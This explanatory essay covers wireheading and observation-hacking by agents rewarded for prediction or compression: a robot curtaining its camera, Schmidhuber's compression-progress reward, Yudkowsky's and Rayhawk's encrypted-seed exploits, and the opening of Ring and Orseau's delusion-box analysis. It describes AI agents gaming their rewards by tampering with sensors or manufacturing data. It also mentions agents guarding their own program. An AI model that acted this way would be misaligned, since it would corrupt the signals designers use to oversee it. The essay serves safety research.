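# Wireheading and observation-hacking by agents that optimise prediction or compression

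## What predictive and compressive objectives reward, and what counts as wireheading

Some proposed designs for artificial agents have no outside task. Instead, a predictive objective rewards the agent for how well it predicts its observations, and a compressive objective rewards it for how briefly it can encode them. Some designs reward improvement at either one. Roboticists adopted such objectives as a form of artificial curiosity, because an agent without an assigned task can still learn from whatever it encounters. These objectives become a problem when the agent can act, because it then has some control over the observations that determine its score.

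Suppose a robot in a busy room is rewarded for predicting what its camera will show next. Its designers hope it will learn how the room works, for example that dropped cups fall and that people come in by the door. But the robot also has an arm, which it can use to draw a curtain across the lens. While the curtain is shut, every frame is black, so the robot can predict each one correctly. It collects nearly all the available reward without learning anything about the room.

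### Observations, models and bits

At each time step, the robot takes an action and receives an observation, which is whatever reaches it through its input channel (here, one camera frame). The robot has access to the room only through these observations. The history is the ordered record of actions and observations so far, and the model is the part of the agent that turns a history into probabilities for the next observation. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) loosely treat observations as the part of the world that acts directly on the sensors, and concede that the boundary is hard to draw.

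A loss scores a forecast after the observation arrives, and lower is better. The usual choice is the log loss: if the model gave probability $p$ to what happened, the loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits. The loss is 1 bit for an event predicted at 1/2, 3 bits for one predicted at 1/8, and 0 for one predicted with certainty. Suppose the robot's model gives each frame of the busy room a probability of 1/8 (real frames are far harder to predict). The total loss over a thousand frames is then 3,000 bits. If the model gives each frame behind the curtain a 0.999 probability of being black, the total loss over a thousand black frames is about 1.4 bits.

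Log loss is measured in bits because it is also the length of a code. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains the connection through arithmetic coding, which turns any probability model into a lossless compressor. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the piece for the symbol that occurs, divides that piece in the same way, and repeats this until the data ends. Then it writes down a short binary number that falls inside the last piece. Three successive symbols with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 leave a piece 1/64 wide, which takes about 6 bits (1 + 2 + 3) to identify. For a whole sequence, the code's length is the summed log loss plus a bit or two.

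Conversely, any compressor yields a predictor if each continuation is given a probability that halves with every extra bit the compressor needs for it. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) recounts how Schmidhuber and Heil, in 1996, trained a network to predict the next character of a text and fed its probabilities to a coder. Today's language models train on the same log loss. Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla 70B, a model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG. On random data, which has no patterns to exploit, the general-purpose compressor gzip left the size about the same, and small language models trained only on Wikipedia text roughly doubled it.

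Those percentages leave out the model, and whoever wants to decode the file needs the model too. Description length is the number of bits needed to encode data, including the model used to encode it. The Human Knowledge Compression Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, written for a prize competition to shrink a gigabyte of Wikipedia, gives it as

$$L(M) + \log_2 \frac{1}{P(X \mid M)},$$

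the length of the model $M$ plus the cost of the data $X$ under that model. A model that simply stores the data makes the second term zero and the first as large as the data. A model that treats every string alike is tiny and saves nothing. The best model lies between these, and the first term can dominate: Delétang and colleagues got a gigabyte of Wikipedia text down to 8.9% with Llama 2 (7B), but counting the model's parameters brought the figure to 1,408.9%. (A program that learns as it reads avoids most of that charge, because the decoder can repeat the learning and nobody has to send the parameters.)

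The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. No program can compute it for every string, so practical compressors only give upper bounds.

For any fixed data $X$, a better predictor is a better compressor. Every contestant has to compress the same Wikipedia file, so a shorter code can only come from better software. The robot's actions, however, shape the data it receives, and a thousand black frames are both easy to predict and easy to compress. Replacing a predictive objective with a compressive one therefore doesn't reduce the robot's incentive to use the curtain.

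### Four objectives, three streams

"Reward the agent for prediction" can mean several things that pull in opposite directions. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, write out a reward formula for each of the main candidates. With $E$ for the prediction error, they come to this:

- Be right about observations: the reward rises as the error falls ($C/E$, with $C$ a constant).
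- Be surprised by them: the reward is the error ($C \cdot E$).
- Improve at predicting them: the reward is $E - E'$, where $E'$ is the error of the updated model on the same observation. Schmidhuber proposed the first formula of this kind in 1991.
- Gain information about their source: the reward is the drop in the agent's uncertainty. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, use a closely related measure, the distance in bits between the agent's beliefs about how the environment works before and after the observation.

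The words "on the same observation" in the third item are important. Oudeyer and Kaplan consider a robot that first tries to predict the movement of a leaf in the wind, then turns to stare at a white wall. Its error drops sharply although it has learnt nothing. A designer who measured improvement by comparing recent errors with earlier ones would reward the robot for turning away and, for the same reason, for drawing the curtain.

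A small calculation shows how much the four objectives differ. Suppose the agent receives 1,000 bits from one of three sources: a constant stream of zeros, a fair coin, or a repeating block of 16 arbitrary bits. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It initially assigns probability 1/2 to the constant stream, because it has often seen the curtain, 1/4 to the coin, and 1/4 to a repeating block, shared equally among the 65,536 possible blocks.

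| Objective and its measure | Constant | Coin flips | Repeating pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be right: correct guesses | 1,000 | about 500 | about 992 |
| Be surprised: total log loss, in bits | 1 | 1,002 | 18 |
| Improve: bits saved on re-encoding the same stream | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| Gain information: shift in beliefs, in bits | 1 | 2 | 18 |

The reward for correct prediction is highest on the constant stream, and the reward for surprise is highest on the coin flips. The other two rewards are highest on the pattern, where there is something to learn. On the coin flips they give 2 bits, for learning that the source is a coin.

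The last two rows agree because this learner is ideal and ends up practically certain of a single hypothesis. Aubret and colleagues treat learning progress as an approximation to information gain. With real neural networks the approximation can be rough, because the measured progress depends on how much a particular training update extracts from a few observations. Even so, both measures drop to practically zero if any of the streams runs for another 1,000 bits, which the table doesn't show, because the agent already knows its source. In contrast, every further 1,000 bits adds another 1,000 to the reward for correct prediction behind the curtain and to the reward for surprise at the coin.

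The top row also shows that the curtain's advantage depends on the room. If the room shows a pattern the agent can fully learn, the constant stream gives the agent 8 more correct guesses in the first 1,000 and none after that. The advantage is larger and permanent if the room is full of people, because they never become fully predictable.

### Wireheading and reward hacking

Wireheading means raising a score by interfering with its measurement instead of doing what the score was meant to measure. The word comes from experiments on rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. According to the introductory site AISafety.info, some of the rats pressed the button that activated the electrode until they died of hunger or thirst.

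*AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking, a broader category than wireheading, as an agent discovering an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Majha and colleagues mention a boat-racing game in which the agent circled one spot to collect a stray bonus and never reached the finishing line. The score counter worked correctly, but the designers had counted the wrong thing. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, class wireheading as the part of reward hacking in which the agent manipulates the measuring process. They separate it because the boat race needs a better scoring rule, whereas wireheading calls for putting the measurement out of the agent's reach.

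Researchers define wireheading differently, though. Majha and colleagues treat wireheading and the exploitation of badly written rewards as separate problems, and conjecture that these are the only two ways an agent's goals can depart from its designers'. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) classifies cases by whether the agent alters the program that computes the reward or the information that program receives. The curtain example belongs to the second category, since the program that compares forecasts with frames still runs exactly as written.

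Whether the curtain counts as wireheading depends on what the designers meant the score to measure. For Everitt and colleagues, an agent tampers with its input when it changes the relation between observations and the task-relevant features of the world beyond the range that the designers meant to allow. Turning the camera stays within that range, but taping a picture of a diamond to the lens does not if the agent's job is to collect diamonds. A bare prediction reward doesn't specify any task-relevant features. It depends only on correct forecasts of frames, even if the frames are black. The robot has therefore wireheaded if the designers meant to measure knowledge of the room, but not if they wanted only correct forecasts. Observation-hacking is a more neutral term that covers any case in which an agent scores well by controlling what it observes.

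Majha and colleagues point out that an agent has a reward incentive to corrupt its observations when its reward depends on them, but not when the reward arrives by a separate path. Predictive and compressive rewards always depend on the observations. Africa and Ting give a sufficient condition for the shortcut to win. If some action is available in every state and always yields the maximum reward of 1, while honest work yields at most $r < 1$ per step, then that action beats honest work in every state by at least $1 - r$. A robot that gets 1 for each correct forecast, and can average 0.9 per step in the room, loses about 0.1 reward for every step it leaves the curtain open.

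This describes the best policy for the stated reward, but training may produce a different one. In the small simulated worlds of Majha and colleagues, agents with limited planning sometimes missed a tile that would have filled their view with gold, while agents that planned further ahead went to it consistently. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) reports the opposite error, in which agents wirehead more than the best policy would. Metoyer gave agents a reward for relieving artificial needs, capped at 0.75 per episode, and an action that reset the needs directly. On the layouts Metoyer checked, the best policy used the reset once or twice and still solved the task, a puzzle with a key and a locked door. Yet only 2 of 80 training runs solved it, compared with 71 of 80 without the reset action. That reward didn't involve prediction, so the result applies to the robot only by analogy, but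 it suggests that a designer can't rule out wireheading just by showing that it doesn't maximise reward.

### Three routes to an easy observation

The curtain works through the sensor, as would a smeared lens or a fault in the camera's electronics. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to have arrived, and stops driving. A curtain that could show any picture the agent chose would be a delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them.

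The robot can also leave the camera alone and work on its surroundings. It can switch off the lamp, clear the shelves, or lock the door so that nobody comes in. The camera then gives a faithful picture of a room that has become dull. Africa and Ting cite a real relative of this trick from 2017, in which a robotic gripper placed itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped it. (They list it as reward hacking rather than wireheading, which shows how thin the line gets once a camera is involved.)

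The robot can also supply the data itself, by pointing the camera at a screen and playing a sequence it already knows. Self-produced data are observations that come from the agent's own output or from a device it built. In this case the lens still works normally, and the rest of the room can keep changing.

Distinguishing these matters because a fix for one may do nothing for the others. A sealed camera housing stops the curtain, but the robot can still use the lamp switch, and a rule against touching anything in the room would still permit a screen built into the robot. Software agents have equivalents. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) groups camera-angle tricks with rewritten tests and exploited logs as ways of altering the medium through which people oversee the system. What an agent would do with a given route depends on its objective. A robot rewarded for surprise would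 gain nothing from black frames and would play static on its screen, while one rewarded for improvement would do best with material it could just about learn.

### Predictors that only receive data

All of this assumes an agent whose actions affect its data. A passive predictor trains on a fixed dataset that its outputs can't change, so it can lower its loss only by forecasting better. Everitt and colleagues say that for tampering to be a means to reward, the agent must be able to cause the tampering, and the tampering must raise the reward the agent observes. A predictor trained on a fixed dataset doesn't meet the first condition.

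However, a system that only makes predictions is not necessarily safe, because people act on forecasts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the resulting feedback loop, in which a deployed model's predictions change the world, the changed world generates new data, and the next version of the model trains on that data. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) names two ways in which a system restricted to forecasting might come to exploit this influence. It might search among possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or it might apply behaviour learned from historical data, which it could not affect, in a setting where it can affect the outcome.

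The training process can also reward influence without any planning by the model. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes to train and select a predictor on fixed data alone, so that manipulating the collection of future data brings no reward in the current run. Its argument also implies that the incentive would return if developers deployed several versions of a model and kept the one with the lowest error on what happened afterwards. A version whose forecasts made people easier to predict would then have an advantage over the others, even if it had no physical means of changing what it observes.

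## Compression progress and the encrypted-data objection (1990–2010)

A robot rewarded only for improving its predictions gets no lasting reward from a curtain that blocks its view, because after a few black frames it has nothing more to learn about them. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who began publishing on artificial curiosity in 1990, developed this kind of reward by fixing problems in a series of earlier ones. By 2009 he was presenting it as the principle behind science, art and humour. In the same year two critics described how an agent could collect the reward without doing any science or art, by hiding a short secret behind a long, random-looking string and then looking the secret up.

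### From prediction error to compression progress

Schmidhuber's first curious agent used a recurrent neural network, which carries forward a memory of earlier inputs, to predict its next sensory input. A controller chose the agent's actions and was rewarded in proportion to the network's error. The agent would have received no reward for blocking its view with a curtain, because black frames cause no errors. But Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, concedes that the design rested on the optimistic assumption that the predictor will improve wherever its error is high.

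Rewarding prediction error fails for static on a television screen, because the error never falls and the reward never stops. Experimenters later saw trained agents settle in front of noise for this reason. It also fails for a real regularity that is too hard for the predictor to learn. In 1991 Schmidhuber therefore rewarded the predictor's improvement instead of its error. He added a network that learned to predict how much the predictor would change over the long term, and based the reward on that estimate. Static gives the predictor wildly varying targets, but over a long run these barely shift its parameters. The added network could learn this, so static stopped earning reward. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) tested a version with four networks in an artificial environment with chance outcomes. This version could outperform earlier systems, which explored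 by ad hoc methods such as random search and didn't model how reliable their own predictions were.

Chance causes another difficulty, because even a perfect model of a chancy world keeps making errors. In 1995 Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber measured the change in the predictor's probabilities instead of the change in its errors. If the predictor gave outcome $x$ probability $p(x)$ before an observation and $q(x)$ afterwards, the usual measure of the shift is the relative entropy

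$$\sum_x q(x)\,\log_2 \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Suppose a door in the robot's room sticks 30% of the time. Updating its estimate from 50% to 30% gives the robot a reward of about 0.12 bits. Once the estimate settles, the reward ends, although the robot still can't predict whether the door will stick next time. This reward is the information gain described in the previous section. Schmidhuber presents it more as a variant for nondeterministic worlds than as the correction of a mistake, and mentions that Baldi and Itti used the same quantity in 2005, under the name "Bayesian surprise", to explain some patterns in where people look.

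A learner that only tracks probabilities can miss many regularities. The digits of π look random in any limited window, so no simple statistical learner will beat guessing at the next one, yet a very short program can generate them all. To reward an agent for finding that program, the measure has to include program length as well as the quality of statistical forecasts. Schmidhuber took a step in this direction in 1997 with two competing modules that wrote small programs as experiments and bet on the results. Each bet transferred reward from the loser to the winner, so each module did best by finding regularities that the other had missed.

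The general form came between 2006 and 2009. The agent keeps its whole history and runs a compressor on it, and a separate learning algorithm tries to improve the compressor. The reward at step $t+1$ is the number of bits that the improvement saves:

$$r(t+1) = C\big(p(t),\, h(\le t+1)\big) - C\big(p(t+1),\, h(\le t+1)\big).$$

Here $h(\le t+1)$ is the history of all observations, actions and rewards up to and including step $t+1$. The compressor is $p(t)$ before learning and $p(t+1)$ after. $C(p,h)$ is the number of bits needed to encode the history $h$ with the compressor $p$, including the length of $p$ itself. Suppose the robot's record takes 5,000,000 bits to encode, and the same record takes 4,600,000 once the robot has learnt how cups fall. The robot receives a one-time reward of 400,000.

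Schmidhuber insists that both terms use the same history. This closes the loophole that Oudeyer and Kaplan described, in which a robot turns from a fluttering leaf to a white wall and the drop in its error is mistaken for learning. He also wants the agent to store its raw data permanently, so that it can't improve its score by forgetting the difficult parts. He estimates that half of a human brain's synapses could hold a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, he notes that each evaluation takes more computation as the history grows, and that the systems built so far looked only at parts of the history and approximated the progress.

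He gives two measures of $C$, and the choice between them matters for the objection below. The first is the length of the program that reproduces the history. The second adds the logarithm of the program's running time, so shortening the program by one bit lowers $C$ as much as halving its running time.

### Science, art and things the agent makes

Like other rewards for improvement, the reward for compression progress is close to zero for a constant stream or for coin flips. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) illustrates this with an agent in the dark and another in front of white noise, both of which should move on.

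Schmidhuber argues that an agent that avoids both the fully known and the unlearnable is left with most of what people value in intellectual life. Newton's law of gravity is a few symbols long and shortens every record of a falling apple, and Einstein's general relativity shortens the record further by accounting for the deviations from Newton. Schmidhuber reserves the word "discovery" for an unusually large saving of this kind. He applies the same idea to music. A song just heard ten times is too predictable, and one with a wholly unfamiliar rhythm and tonality seems arbitrary, so listeners do best with a song whose pattern is new but quick to learn. He attributes the joy of a good drawing or a joke to finding that several familiar things share a shorter description than expected. In his view, scientists differ from artists mainly in that they write the regularity down formally.

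He acknowledged that the evidence for this as a theory of human taste was thin. To go beyond anecdote, he proposed experiments asking people whether their enjoyment peaks when their predictions improve fastest. A blogger for the journal The New Atlantis (2009), reporting live on his talk that October at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, objected that much creativity adds complexity instead of removing it. The blogger argued that people who admire a Jackson Pollock painting admire the painting itself, not some simple equation behind it. This may well be right about people, but it doesn't affect what an artificial agent would do if given this reward.

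For that question, the important words in Schmidhuber's theory are "create" and "discover", which he uses side by side. A curious agent may find data with an unknown regularity, as a physicist does, or make such data, as an artist does, and the formula rewards both equally. In his overview of the theory, Schmidhuber describes an agent living among red boxes, each containing a new pattern that is easy to learn, and blue boxes containing noise. The agent soon learns to open the next red box, which demonstrates, as he intends, that the reward is learnable. But an agent able to build things could make red boxes itself instead of only finding them.

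### The encrypted stream and the hidden seed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI safety, raised the problem in the question period after the talk. He reports in *Unforeseen maximum* that Schmidhuber had proposed gains in compressing sensory data as the best and most moral goal for an AI. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with this goal would build devices that generate secret keys, encrypt highly regular streams of ones and zeros with those keys, and then reveal the keys.

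The device first picks a random key. It stretches the key into a long random-looking sequence, combines that sequence with a stream of ones, and sends the result to the agent. Without the key, the agent can't distinguish the result from coin flips and has to store it bit by bit. Then the device displays the key. The agent can now replace the whole stored stream with an instruction to encrypt that number of ones with the key, and under the formula, it scores nearly the full length of the stream. Yudkowsky says in *AI Alignment*, the text of a 2016 talk published on the website of his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that this is what really "maxes out" the goal.

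That claim holds, at least approximately. Suppose the compressor never uses more than the raw length to store a new observation, which it can ensure by leaving hard-to-compress data as it is. Then the agent's lifetime reward can't exceed the length of the initial record plus the number of raw bits that come in, because the agent can only save bits it was already using. Real observations always contain some noise that never compresses, so genuine science falls well short of this limit. The device nearly reaches it, because its data is first stored at full length and later compresses almost completely.

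Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* applies the objection to the way designers choose goals in general. It writes $U$ for the goal the designer programs and $V$ for what the designer actually values. The designer considers a set of policies, finds that "do art and science" scores highest of these on $U$, and sees that it also scores well on $V$. The agent searches a larger set. If that set contains a policy with a higher $U$ and a far lower $V$, such as building encryption devices, a good enough search will find it. The essay suggests that Schmidhuber missed the device because people looking for the maximum of a function tend to search among options they already like.

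The objection is strongest against an agent whose only goal is compression progress. Schmidhuber's proposal in his papers is more modest than the one Yudkowsky reports. He treats compression progress as an internal reward combined with an external one, for example by simple addition, and states that the real purpose of many systems is to solve problems that somebody sets them. He also explicitly leaves aside the possibility that curiosity might do harm. An external reward wouldn't remove the incentive to use the device, though. If the two rewards are simply added, and the device yields a million bits at a time, the external reward has to be very large to compete.

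Steve Rayhawk made a closely related objection the same year in a private communication. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) reports it as a thought experiment. The experiment needs only a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short random input (the seed) into a long sequence that looks random. The agent generates $2^n$ bits from an $n$-bit seed that it could read but hasn't, and records the sequence at full length. It then reads the seed and replaces the sequence with the seed and the generator's code.

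With $n = 20$, the sequence is $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 bits long, about 131 kilobytes. Reading the seed shrinks it to 20 bits plus a constant for the generator. If the generator takes 2,000 bits to describe, the first round yields 1,046,556 bits. The next round can use a new seed with the same generator, whose code is already part of the compressor, so it yields 1,048,556. By comparison, the robot earned 400,000 bits for learning how cups fall, and it can't earn them again. Nobody would call the string interesting, and Looks says the same of any such sequence.

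In the previous section's terms, this is observation-hacking through data the agent produces itself. The camera works, and the bits are counted correctly. As with the curtain, it is also wireheading if the designers meant the score to measure knowledge of the world outside the agent, but not if they wanted compression gains of any kind.

### When the trick pays

Looks shows that the payoff depends on how the cost $C$ treats computing time and on which compression programs the agent can find.

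Suppose first that computing time is unlimited. An agent that knows the generator but not the seed can then write a short program that tries every possible seed, compares the beginning of each output with a stored prefix of the real sequence, and continues with the seed that matches. A prefix of roughly 20 bits is enough to pick one seed out of a million (a few more bits make false matches unlikely). The agent can therefore encode the sequence in about 20 bits plus a constant whether or not it has seen the seed, so looking up the seed does not shorten the encoding.

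Schmidhuber's second measure also counts the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps a computation takes. Printing the sequence takes about $2^{20}$ steps, whose logarithm is 20. Trying all $2^{20}$ seeds takes about $20 \times 2^{20}$ steps, whose logarithm is about 24.3, because each seed needs a comparison of about 20 bits. Learning the seed therefore saves the difference, $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits.

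The trick only pays in full when the search is beyond the agent's reach. Leaving out the constant for the generator, which is the same throughout, the three cases for $n = 20$ come to this:

| How the agent's limits enter | Cost before reading the seed | Cost after | Reward, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time is free | about 20 | about 20 | about 0 |
| Time has a logarithmic cost | about 44.3 | about 40 | about 4.3 |
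| The agent can't carry out or find the search | 1,048,576 | 20 | 1,048,556 |

Unfortunately, the theory is about the agents in the last row. Schmidhuber intended compression progress for systems with limited computing power. An agent with unlimited power would compress any given history optimally from the start and have no progress left to make. Looks concludes that the behaviour will certainly not occur if time is no constraint, but that this is little comfort because real agents are too constrained to try every seed.

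A 20-bit seed is too short to hide anything from a modern computer, which can check a million candidates in a moment. But the seed's length need not grow with the logarithm of the string's length. Yudkowsky's version uses cryptographic keys, which are commonly 128 bits long. There are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ such keys, so a machine trying a trillion per second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. The agent now earns 1,048,448 bits from the same million-bit string when the key appears, and it cannot feasibly compress the string earlier.

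A logarithmic time penalty would still help, but only in theory. By the earlier calculation, a 128-bit key would yield a reward of about 115 bits instead of 4.3, which is tiny next to a million. But that figure assumes the agent counts a search program it could never run. In Schmidhuber's scheme, the agent evaluates each compressor by running it on the history, so a program that needs ten billion billion years doesn't count. The agent would therefore have stored the string at full length, and would receive the full million bits of reward when the key appeared.

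### Weighting the data, or moving the boundary

Looks proposed giving zero weight to progress on a pseudorandom sequence and positive weight to progress on things like the contents of books or images of human faces. He admitted that this was less elegant than the original principle, but suggested that it was more practical. He also thought it was closer to how people work, since people care about faces and relationships before they know anything about how compressible these are.

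The weighting stops the basic version of the trick, but it has two weaknesses. First, somebody has to write the weights, which then encode most of what the designers value. The attraction of compression progress was that a single formula would lead to science and art without anyone having to specify them. Second, an agent can manufacture data with a positive weight. Instead of ones and zeros, the device can encrypt a long series of computer-generated faces. If the weight depends on what the decoded data look like, the faces qualify, and the agent gets its reward from the key as before. Yudkowsky argues more generally that if the designer adds a penalty to exclude one bad option, the agent's next-best option will often be a similar one that the penalty doesn't cover.

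Weights that depend on the source of the data are harder to get around. The designers could count progress only on a particular library of books, or on data from instruments that the agent can't reach. Proposals from 2026 to score progress on protected data take a similar approach. But this approach depends on the protection, which has to withstand an agent that gains by breaking it.

Another reply to the objection is that "increase the compression of your observations" is a perfectly good aim, but the agent misplaces the boundary between itself and the world. It treats a box on its own desk as part of the outside world, even though it built the box and can open it whenever it likes. If it counted the box as part of itself, the key would never have been unknown in any meaningful sense, and reading it would bring no progress.

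This objection has some merit. The formula treats anything beyond the input channel as unknown, so a fact stored in the compressor counts as known but one written on paper next to the camera does not. This is a strange boundary for an agent that can write on paper, but it is hard to find a better one. If the agent treated everything it could easily look up as already known, it would get no reward for reading the seed, but it would also get none for taking a physics textbook off the shelf. The textbook should earn a large reward, because it lets the agent compress its record of every falling object it has seen.

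The boundary could instead depend on who put the regularity there. The textbook describes laws that existed before the agent did, whereas the agent planted the seed itself. This rule is better, and it would exclude both Rayhawk's sequence and Yudkowsky's device. But it would also exclude art as Schmidhuber describes it, because his artists earn their reward by making things with a hidden regularity. He reports hundreds of failed attempts before he found a simple geometrical scheme for drawing a face. To apply the rule, an agent would also need to trace the causes of its observations reliably, even when it had paid or persuaded somebody else to build the device. And the rule doesn't cover secrets that nobody planted for the agent's benefit. An agent that recorded somebody's encrypted but repetitive radio signals would still gain from stealing the key.

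The boundary reply identifies a real defect in the formula, but it doesn't defend the objective as stated. Designers who specify which regularities belong to the world and which to the agent are changing the objective, much as Looks did with his weights.

### Predicting where progress will come from

Sixteen years after Looks, Schmidhuber returned to the question of what makes data interesting, this time with self-improving AI systems in mind. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) describe a cycle in which a system learns from data, generates new data or tasks, and learns from those. They want the cycle to run without people filtering the material. A system that simply trains on its own output tends to degrade (model collapse), so the cycle needs some criterion for choosing what to generate. The encrypted-data objection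 matters more here than it did in 2009, because the system is now meant to learn from data it produces itself.

In *Position*, their slides for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Schmidhuber and Herrmann review the criteria for interestingness that others have proposed. A system that seeks out objects it has rarely encountered eventually visits everything equally often and stops learning. One that seeks prediction error is drawn to noise. Information gain, learning progress and compression progress overlap, and all avoid noise, but only compression progress penalises the size of the model. All three measure progress only after the system has made the effort to learn, whereas a system choosing between a thousand possible tasks needs to know beforehand which will be worth the effort. Schmidhuber and Herrmann therefore define interestingness as the compression progress to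 expect "under further engagement".

To study whether anyone can predict this, Herrmann and Schmidhuber use a curve they call a complexity-runtime profile. For a string $x$, it plots $K^r(x)$, the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $r$ steps, against the time limit $r$. With a very small limit, the shortest program just contains the string, so the curve starts at the string's length. As the limit rises, shorter programs that need more time fit within it, and the curve drops until it reaches the Kolmogorov complexity, below which no program can go. Each drop is a breakthrough that more computation makes possible. A random string has a flat curve, and a string with a simple pattern has one early drop. For a few strings, the curve keeps dropping even at enormous time limits.

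The main result concerns someone who has followed the curve up to some point and wants to know whether it will drop again. Let $t$ be the point reached and $\hat m$ the point of the last drop. The difference $t - \hat m$ is the stagnation length. If the string comes from a distribution in which all strings of the same length are equally likely, the probability of a further drop is

$$2^{-(t-\hat m) + O(\log \hat n)},$$

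where $\hat n$ is the length of the string and the $O(\log \hat n)$ term stands for a correction that grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of that length. Apart from the correction, each extra unit without a breakthrough halves the chance of another.

The proof works by counting. If $\hat k$ is the description length reached so far, about $2^{\hat k - \hat m}$ strings have curves that match the observed one and never drop again, while only about $2^{\hat k - t}$ have matching curves that do drop again. Dividing the second number by the first gives the exponent. The expected number of bits still to be saved falls at the same exponential rate, and the size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter compared with how recent the last one was.

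Two qualifications limit how far this applies to a working system. For a string of a million bits, $\log_2 \hat n$ is 20, so the correction can easily outweigh a stagnation length of 10. The formula is informative only when the stagnation is much longer than that. Also, $t$ and $\hat m$ are measured in bits of program length, not seconds. The proof converts these to running times through the Busy Beaver function, which gives the largest number of steps that a halting program of a given length can take. This function grows faster than any computable function, so most of the running times involved are physically impossible.

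The result also depends on the assumed distribution. If strings with short programs are more likely, the chance of a further drop still falls exponentially, but it is larger by a factor of roughly the number of bits still open to compression. The expected saving is larger by roughly the square of that number. If the distribution also penalises slow programs, the expected progress is practically zero, because a better description would probably have been found by now.

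Herrmann and Schmidhuber checked the result at realistic running times by running every program up to a certain length in three very simple programming systems. They ran about 120 million programs in one, 34 million in another and 2.3 billion in the third, each for up to 100,000 steps. In all three, the average remaining progress shrank as the number of steps since the last breakthrough grew. The penalty for slow programs mattered less than in the theory. The strings came from tiny programs with no adversary involved, so the experiments support the general tendency but provide no evidence about deliberately hidden structure.

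Whether the rule would steer an agent away from a string with a hidden seed depends on whose curve the agent consults. This is an inference from the definitions of Herrmann and Schmidhuber, not a result of theirs.

Hiding the seed does not change the ideal curve, because $K^r(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that exists, whether or not anyone has found it. A fast program containing the seed exists from the beginning, so the ideal curve for Rayhawk's million-bit string falls almost to the bottom as soon as the time limit allows the generator to finish, and then stays flat. The string is simple and has no further structure to find, so reading the seed would not count as a breakthrough, and an agent that could see this curve would ignore the device.

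Herrmann and Schmidhuber justify applying their analysis to machine learning by assuming that a well-calibrated system will stay close to the ideal curve. Encryption is designed to make this assumption fail. As long as the key is secret, the best description a real agent can find stays at a million bits, even though the ideal one is a few thousand at most.

The rule gives some protection at first when applied to the progress curve that the agent can observe. An encrypted string shows no progress however long the agent works on it. Under the rule, the agent should give up after enough stagnation, so an agent that judged every string on its own record would stop working on it before the key appeared. It would also have no reason to build a device unless it could foresee the reward.

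The protection disappears once the agent has seen a key. Herrmann and Schmidhuber evaluate a new object by adding it to everything the system already knows, and they single out the case where the object makes a shorter description of the old record possible. They regard this as what it means to be interesting in context. For the learner, a 128-bit key that shortens a million-bit record fits the description about as well as anything could. The agent can now also judge the device as a whole, as a source of many strings. Every key brings another breakthrough, so the last one is always recent, and under the stagnation rule the agent should now stay with the device.

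The agent could also learn to recognise such devices by their content, but this would still lead it to them. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that taking content into account amounts to choosing a different prior distribution, for example expecting steady progress from mathematical proofs and an early plateau from noisy data. An agent with experience of the device would rightly expect a large saving after every encrypted string, just as the agent among the boxes rightly expected a pattern in every red one. Because the agent seeks compression progress, a more accurate forecast of that progress would only bring it to the device sooner.

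Of the criteria Herrmann and Schmidhuber discuss, a language model that judges what people would find worthwhile is the most likely to reject the device. This is close to Looks's weights, except that the model's training data replaces a list that somebody has to write, and an agent could presumably try to deceive the model with encrypted faces too. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that such judges work in practice but doubt that they will suffice in the long run, because people and machines may not learn from the same things, and they want systems that can make progress in areas human intuition hasn't reached. But a judge that doesn't take human interests into account has no basis for ranking a new law of physics above an encrypted string of a million 1s.

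## The delusion box (2011)

An agent with unlimited computing power would gain almost nothing from a hidden seed, but depending on its goal, it might still benefit from tampering with its observations. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) considered four such agents with different goals and gave each a "delusion box", a device for rewriting its observations. They argued that three of them would use the box constantly, including the one whose goal is correct prediction, and that only the agent seeking knowledge would mostly leave it alone. In the second half of the paper, the environment can also rewrite the agent's own program, and some of the agents then have little reason to do anything except protect that program.

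### The universal agent

All four agents share a design based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an agent that makes the best possible use of its experience. No computer could run such an agent, but Ring and Orseau want to know how an agent with no limits would pursue a goal. They use this design because only an incomputable agent is sure to find the best strategy.

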